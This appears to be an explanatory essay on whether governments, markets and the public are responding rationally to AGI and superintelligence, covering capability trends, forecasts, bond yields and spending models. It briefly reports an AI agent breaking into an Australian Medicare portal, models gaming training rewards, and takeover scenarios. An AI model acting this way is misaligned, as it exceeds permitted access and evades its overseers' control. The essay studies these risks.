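# Is the world responding rationally to the prospect of AGI and superintelligence?

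## What would it mean for the world to respond rationally?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A few frontier AI companies, meaning those that train the most capable models, are trying to build one or both. Many of the people who build advanced AI, and many who study it, say that the world is handling its arrival worse than a sensible and coordinated civilisation would. This charge is serious but vague, because it could mean that people are wrong about what is coming, that they see it and do too little, or that each of them acts sensibly but the combined result is still bad. These problems have different remedies, and any one of them could exist without the others.

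People use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that "human-level AI" leaves open which humans and which abilities, and instead defines AGI as high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. This excludes a chess program, which is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that needs a person to check every step, which is general but not autonomous. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reserves "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of humans, a much higher bar than beating any single expert. Since September 2026, US government documents have also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so in those documents the phrase may refer only to today's chatbots. The researchers quoted below use the older, stronger sense.

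Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI might not meet that definition. Genewein and colleagues allow that it could turn out to be a "normal technology", whose effects are about as large as those of the internet or the smartphone and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

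The best-known measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software and AI research, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which compounds to roughly a factor of ten per year. The figure stood at about an hour in March 2025. Recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among them, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports. (The week is the human's, and a model fails about half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon.)

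Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have recently proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Growth in computing underlies this pace, and the same report splits that growth into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They acknowledge that it is uncertain how much ability each tenfold increase adds.

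Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's grades for newer models rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case, using data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. Extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's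 internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

That enormous gap comes mostly from what each side measures. Benchmark tasks have a clear specification and a way of scoring them, and much office work has neither. The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the length of checkable technical tasks AI can do is doubling every few months, but not that AI can do a week of anyone's job.

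AI research deserves separate attention because AI models can be used to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October 2026 examination of Anthropic's research. METR found that capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. This is short of runaway acceleration, but it suggests that recursive self-improvement has begun.

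### Why people think the stakes are high

*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence for now, argues that nothing obvious stops AI at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is far easier than enlarging a brain. In Go, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI improves as quickly at research, persuasion and military planning, a great deal depends on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).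 Current training rewards a model for a high score on a task, and the model can learn to get that score in ways its developers didn't intend.

Concern of this kind reached the mainstream in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, who by MIRI's account are the three most cited living scientists in the field, and, as Aguirre notes, the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, but Hinton has given several. He has called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number" to give to governments, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent,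 drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) MIRI is more pessimistic and expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Paul Christiano, who devised the method of training models on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that this meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a week later, speaking in a personal capacity, Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin,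 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano also estimated a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Some are for extinction and others are for takeover, which Christiano thinks is reasonably likely to kill many people, though everyone might survive. They cover periods from one year to twenty. Several assume that nobody slows down, so they partly reflect how the speaker expects people to behave. And a person who says 10% on one occasion and over 50% on another is not giving a precise measurement. But the figures do show that some very well-informed people consider disaster a real possibility within a few years, which is reason enough to ask how well the world is responding.

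The hoped-for benefits are of a similar size, and a sensible response has to count them too. *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, by a researcher who worries about AGI, describes the dream as centuries of research compressed into months and billions of lives saved by ending most disease. Aguirre describes the financial prize for companies as a significant fraction of the $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. Genewein and colleagues offer a more sober picture. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A village clinic could then afford expert-level research on a neglected disease. Delay would also mean that people die of things that AI might have cured.

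### The world is not one agent

Individual rationality means that a person or organisation chooses well given its own beliefs, aims and options. A person who believes the house is on fire and carries on reading is irrational in this sense. This standard can't be applied directly to the world, because the world has no single mind that holds beliefs and picks actions. It is made up of companies, investors, ministries and several billion members of the public, who know and want different things. Collective rationality means that a group reaches an outcome its members prefer to the others they could have reached together.

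Individually rational choices can leave everyone worse off. Ten friends go out to dinner and agree to split the bill evenly. The steak costs £20 more than the pasta, and each of them would enjoy it about £5 more. If they paid separately, nobody would order it. But with a shared bill, ordering the steak adds only £2 to a person's own share, so everyone orders it. Each friend then pays £20 more for something worth £5 more to them, and is £15 worse off than if all ten had eaten pasta. Explaining the arithmetic wouldn't help, since they may have understood it from the start, but a different arrangement, such as separate bills, would.

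Economists call this a collective action problem: each party does what is best for itself, but they all like the result less than one they could have reached together. The worry is that AI developers and governments are in the same position, and that this leads them to race, developing AI faster or less carefully than they would without rivals. Models of racing address whether the incentives really have this structure. AI may also differ from the dinner example. All ten friends dislike the result, whereas some AI developers may be happy with the present speed, and the people who bear much of the risk have no part in the decision. Where that is so, the problem is that some people are imposing a danger on others, which an agreement among the developers would not solve.

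### Three tests

The belief test is whether people change their confidence when evidence arrives, by about as much as the evidence warrants and in whichever direction it points. People can pass it even if their earlier forecasts were wrong, and plenty of careful people have made forecasting errors about AI. Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month as one reason for a change of view. Naam looks at company data on everyday work and urges forecasters to expect slower progress. Both pass the test, though they reach very different conclusions. Evidence also has to reach the people who need it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers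 go faster. An outsider can reasonably remain unsure after reading it.

The next test, the effort test, is whether effort is proportionate to the stakes, given those beliefs. The result depends largely on what the beliefs are. A minister who honestly puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and does nothing about it is consistent, so any argument with that minister should be about the evidence. An executive who signs a statement about extinction and then treats safety as an afterthought fails by their own standards. The stakes can be large even when the odds are low. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million deaths in expectation. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* argues that standard cost-benefit reasoning may be enough to justify a focus on risks of this scale, without any special concern for the far future.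 But proportionate effort also depends on what the effort achieves. Money that doesn't lower the risk is wasted however large the risk is, and the benefits lost to delay have to be weighed against any reduction in risk.

The coordination test is whether the parties coordinate where acting alone fails. Christiano's comments on security illustrate which problems need coordination and which don't. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which would take months and possibly a year. A company that stopped by itself would lose ground to rivals that carried on, so a pause requires agreement, and Christiano thought one reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. But Christiano also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies'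 systems. A company can keep amateurs out without an agreement, so it can't blame the race entirely if it neglects to, although competition may well be taking up its engineers' time.

### Judging decisions without knowing how they turn out

Whether a decision is rational depends on what people knew, or could easily have found out, when they made it, rather than on how it turned out. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely still made a bad decision. Likewise, if the next few years pass without an AI disaster, that won't show that the world responded wisely. Nor would a disaster by itself show that people were foolish, since a 2% risk can be worth taking and still goes wrong one time in fifty.

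Outcomes carry some information, but less than people tend to read into them. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a takeover within three years at 50%, another puts it at 1%, and the three years pass without one. The second forecaster gave that result a 99% chance and the first gave it 50%, so the odds in favour of the second roughly double. Anyone who initially thought the first forecaster ten times more likely to be right should still favour the first by about five to one. With a safer subject, one could wait for more trials, but a takeover would probably rule out any more.

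The world's response can be judged against two standards. The first is an ideal civilisation, in which people share what they know and keep their agreements, and nobody profits from endangering others. The world fails that standard almost automatically, as it would on road safety or tax policy, so we learn little about AI in particular from the failure. The second is the best that real institutions have managed with earlier dangers, given rival states, short election cycles and incomplete science. Falling short of that standard is a much stronger criticism, because people have already shown that they can do better.

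The historical standard has a weakness too, since matching it might not be enough. If a government passed a good law two years after the evidence for it appeared, that would be quick for most legislatures. But if the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold over those two years.

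## Have beliefs kept up with the evidence?

Forecasts are the easiest beliefs to check, because they come with numbers and dates. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A reader who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to eighteen months" would have done pretty well.

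Several of the clearest misses in Todd's scoring are forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on which he also sits. The panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
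| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

The worst forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in September 2026, which its AI agents had found. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

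Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. Superforecasters' revenue forecasts were off by about half a year, a small miss for such a young industry. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the whole frontier industry may turn out too high. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Few expected large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. So people underestimated AI's capabilities by a lot, and its use by rather less.

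All these misses also share a cause, so they count for less than their number suggests. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable but led to a series of forecasts that were too low. Todd also made a mistake that was harder to excuse, reading a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both errors and was forecasting more accurately, which is what the belief test requires.

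The record looks different depending on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that have come due, four of which were wrong. The five include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site picks the most prominent predictions, though, and those tend to be bold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a fairer sample, the forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so the results don't show which group to trust on the long-term danger.

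### What interest rates should show

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed inferring beliefs about AI from long-term interest rates, because investors lose money when they are wrong, while forecasters lose only a little reputation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead by then have none. In both cases, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates (what a lender earns after inflation) should rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly.

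The simplest version of the theory is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the annual real interest rate over some period, and g is the annual growth rate of consumption over the same period. γ (gamma) measures how fast extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles gets half as much benefit from one more dollar. ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, and it combines impatience with the yearly chance of dying before they can spend the money. Savings are only useful if someone is alive to spend them, so a 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about 5 percentage points to ρ, and therefore to r.

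With γ = 1 and impatience of 1% a year, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, which economists call explosive growth, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but investors see a 5% chance of extinction every year, the rate is about 8%. In the post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

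These examples assume that investors are sure of what is coming. The effect on interest rates is much smaller when they aren't. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance of extinction during the life of a ten-year bond. There is then an 80% chance that the repayment will be of any use to them, and about 2.3 extra percentage points of interest a year would make up for the risk. If the same 20% is spread over a thirty-year bond, the extra interest is about 0.75 points a year. A 20% chance of explosive growth can't add more than this either, because at most it makes the repayment worthless to investors who have become enormously rich. Rates are therefore a good way to detect confident beliefs, but not moderate ones.

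Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory requires. Chow and colleagues found that real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the US, UK, Australia and Canada were higher before periods of faster growth. Humanity hasn't gone extinct before, so evidence on how people respond to that prospect has to come from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people were responding to a diagnosis or an available medicine, so their behavior is only weak evidence of how investors respond to reading about superintelligence.

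At the end of 2022, the US real rate was 1.6% on both ten-year and thirty-year bonds. In autumn 2021, the UK had sold a fifty-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power over those fifty years. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

### Where rates stand in 2026

Rates have risen since. The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is 1.3 points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI were the only cause, the rise would imply that investors had gone from seeing no chance to seeing about a 12% chance that AI will make money useless within ten years, by killing everyone or by making everyone rich. Many worried researchers give estimates not far from that.

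But AI is not the only cause. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that real yields across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up even if nobody involved expects explosive growth. In November, MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributed the latest rise to worries that the US central bank would raise rates to slow inflation.

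Economists have tried to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by measuring how yields move around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compares yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 with yields around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, expected AGI sooner. It was small and statistically insignificant around the other 13.

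This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. Under the simple theory, each release made investors expect slower growth, or made them think an extreme outcome less likely by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to nearly 3 points a year, which is hard to believe when the models were improving. Andrews and Farboodi call the theory's assumptions implausible. They conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because otherwise new chatbots wouldn't move the price of government debt. The result remains statistically significant without any single release, but removing certain pairs or trios makes it insignificant.

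Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the underlying real rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Most US estimates have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, but in the three-day windows around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise and central bank meetings explained none of it, so they call the rise a puzzle. Their result doesn't independently confirm the earlier work, because they also used model releases as their AI dates. Investors learn about AI on other days too, from leaks, company accounts and their own use of it.

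### Objections to the test

The strongest objection to the test concerns who holds the bonds. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a paper by Caleb Maresca, models an economy in which AI automates most human work and the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds get little of this and may see their wages fall, so they want to save more. In the model's main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Chow and colleagues had responded to the inequality objection in 2023 by arguing that asset prices reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its wish to spend early should outweigh other people's wish to save. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without nearly everybody gaining. Maresca's model shows that their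 first argument fails if the rich mostly hold assets other than safe bonds, and the fall in yields around AI model releases fits Maresca's account better than theirs.

Uncertainty also pulls rates down. When future growth is uncertain, the rule gains a third term, r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V, where V is the variance of growth. People who fear they might end up poor, for example by losing their jobs to AI, save as a precaution. The risk of a disaster that ruins people without killing them can therefore lower rates, while the risk of extinction raises them, and an investor who sees some risk of both might not move rates at all. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI invents things that people badly want and can't buy today, such as a cure for ageing, money may stay valuable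 however rich they get, which gives them good reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept this point for growth, but it doesn't change the effect of extinction risk.

There are also limits to arbitrage, the practical obstacles that stop traders from correcting a wrong price. If real rates are too low, traders who notice can bet on a rise, and enough of these bets would push rates up. Chow and colleagues put the profit available in US government bonds alone at $1 trillion. But a trader can be right about AI and still go bankrupt while waiting, and nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Chow and colleagues reply that the trader needn't wait for the end, because the bet pays off as soon as other investors come to agree. The trader can also borrow at low rates and spend the money now. But if other investors come to agree only in the last few months, the bet ties up money for years,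 and few funds would let a manager make it.

An investor who shared Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of a takeover within three years, and who thought money would be useless afterwards, would have to double their money in that time to break even, a return of 26% a year. Two-year US government bonds paid 4.86% in early December, before inflation. The test still shows that investors as a group don't believe anything like this, or aren't acting on it. Bond prices can't show whether they believe in a 10% chance over ten years.

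Company spending suggests more faith in AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and are forecast to spend about double that in 2026. They add that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The executives who approved this spending must expect their own companies, at least, to grow a great deal. We can infer little from it about how dangerous they think AI is.

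### What the public believes

The general public did badly in Todd's scoring, but it isn't complacent. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Poll answers can vary greatly with the wording, but Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

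Americans aren't typical of the world. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. They can all read about the same models, so evidence about AI capabilities can't explain much of the difference. Perhaps it comes from trust in government or from what people expect technology to do for their incomes.

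A poll answer of "somewhat concerned" could mean almost anything and commits the respondent to nothing, so what people do is more informative. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026, but they talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Students have reacted much more sharply. Undergraduate enrolment in US computing courses fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, Business Standard reported in October, and graduate programmes have lost 27% of their students over two years. Press coverage links this to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. So people are changing their careers because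 of AI, but they seem to be doing it to protect their wages, and few can be doing it because they fear for human survival.

The 73% could be sincere and still save about as much as before, because the arithmetic above applies to households too. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should discount the future by about one extra percentage point a year, which would hardly change their bank balance. The explanation for votes and careers is more ordinary. One person's vote won't slow AI down, while a degree in a shrinking field will hurt the person who takes it.

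### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, predicted in 2017 that people would react late to AGI even when the signs were visible. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, 10% did. People look to others to judge whether there is an emergency, and everyone looks calm while doing so. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody looks foolish for getting up.

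Yudkowsky argued that no event would make people agree it was time to act on AGI, because experts can't reliably tell how close a breakthrough is, even one they will make themselves. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky expected each new AI result to impress some people while others explained why it didn't count, so those who wanted to wait for agreement would wait until it was too late. The researchers who expected a Millennium-type solution in 2054 would be another example of experts misjudging how close a breakthrough is.

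The events of 2026 support about half of this. Some people did respond to the warning signs. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model in September because it did badly in alignment tests. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on other countries to agree that humans must keep control. The students in Yudkowsky's example were mostly afraid of looking silly, and that fear has clearly weakened if heads of government talk like this in public.

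The part about agreement has held up better. Each of these people reacted to something different, and none of the events settled the argument for everyone else. In mid-November a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, while a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, although the rush to patch flaws that AI had found may have contributed. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the outages were a warning about AI.

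AI companies can also act without a specific warning. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

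## How much should be spent on reducing the danger, and how much is?

A six-week delay costs Anthropic money, as most precautions do. To apply the effort test, we need to know how much people would pay for precautions if they acted on their own beliefs. Economists' standard tool for this is the value of a statistical life.

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with an added 1-in-10,000 chance of death. On average one of them dies each year, and together they collect $10 million. Their choices imply a value of $10 million per statistical life. Nobody would sell their own life at that price; the number only describes how people trade money against small risks. US government agencies use such figures to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5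 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. US output per head is about $85,000 a year, so by this standard Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk. That is a large sum, but it would protect all the years they have left, perhaps forty, and they could pay it off at about 12% of output a year for ten years, or 6% for twenty.

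The calculation extrapolates beyond the evidence. Agencies usually look at what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. People would run out of money before they paid a hundred times as much for everything they value. The $100,000 is also for removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model that allows for precautions that only partly work. A typical person has an income, spends an amount x on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, c. After a period of T years, humanity faces a single danger of extinction, with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

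u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best choice, one more dollar does equal good either way:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

The left side is the benefit of consuming that dollar. The right side is how far the dollar lowers the chance of extinction, times the value of the life at stake. Jones rearranges this into

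s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The value of life, v, is the least uncertain, at about 180 years ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). The values of η and δ are mostly guesses.

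In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. No amount of money can remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
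| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but optimal spending was still zero in 13% of the runs.

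The model recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar does too little good. As an approximation, Jones gives the condition

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and W is what removing all of that risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The same goes for a risk of 0.1%.

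The March 2025 version of the paper has a mistake in its units that changes the answer. The 10 in that sum shouldn't be there, because the model counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, removes a quarter of a 1% risk, which is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars do better than the average, but they still return only about 40 cents each.

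With the units corrected, the best amount to spend in the baseline is nothing for a 1% risk, and spending becomes worthwhile only above about 2.4%. The 15.8% of GDP is the right amount for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% is right for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although they weren't asked specifically about the next ten years. So, on these assumptions, people who hold the typical expert view should still want very large spending.

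Using a different method, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reach a high figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever, even if the danger is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks, and his estimate is at the very bottom of the expert range. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But they compare a future with dangerous AI to one where AI's benefits are certain, so the 10% pays for complete safety. It is an upper limit on what a perfect solution would be worth, and is little help in deciding how much to spend on the imperfect ones available.

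### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley list precautions that a government could buy and check whether they would pass the test that US agencies apply to road safety. The list includes better protective equipment and vaccines, a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

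Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is steady. Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one this decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

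They then assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average across 330 million people. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits exceed the cost even if people born later are given no weight. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction and more usual values for life and discounting, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

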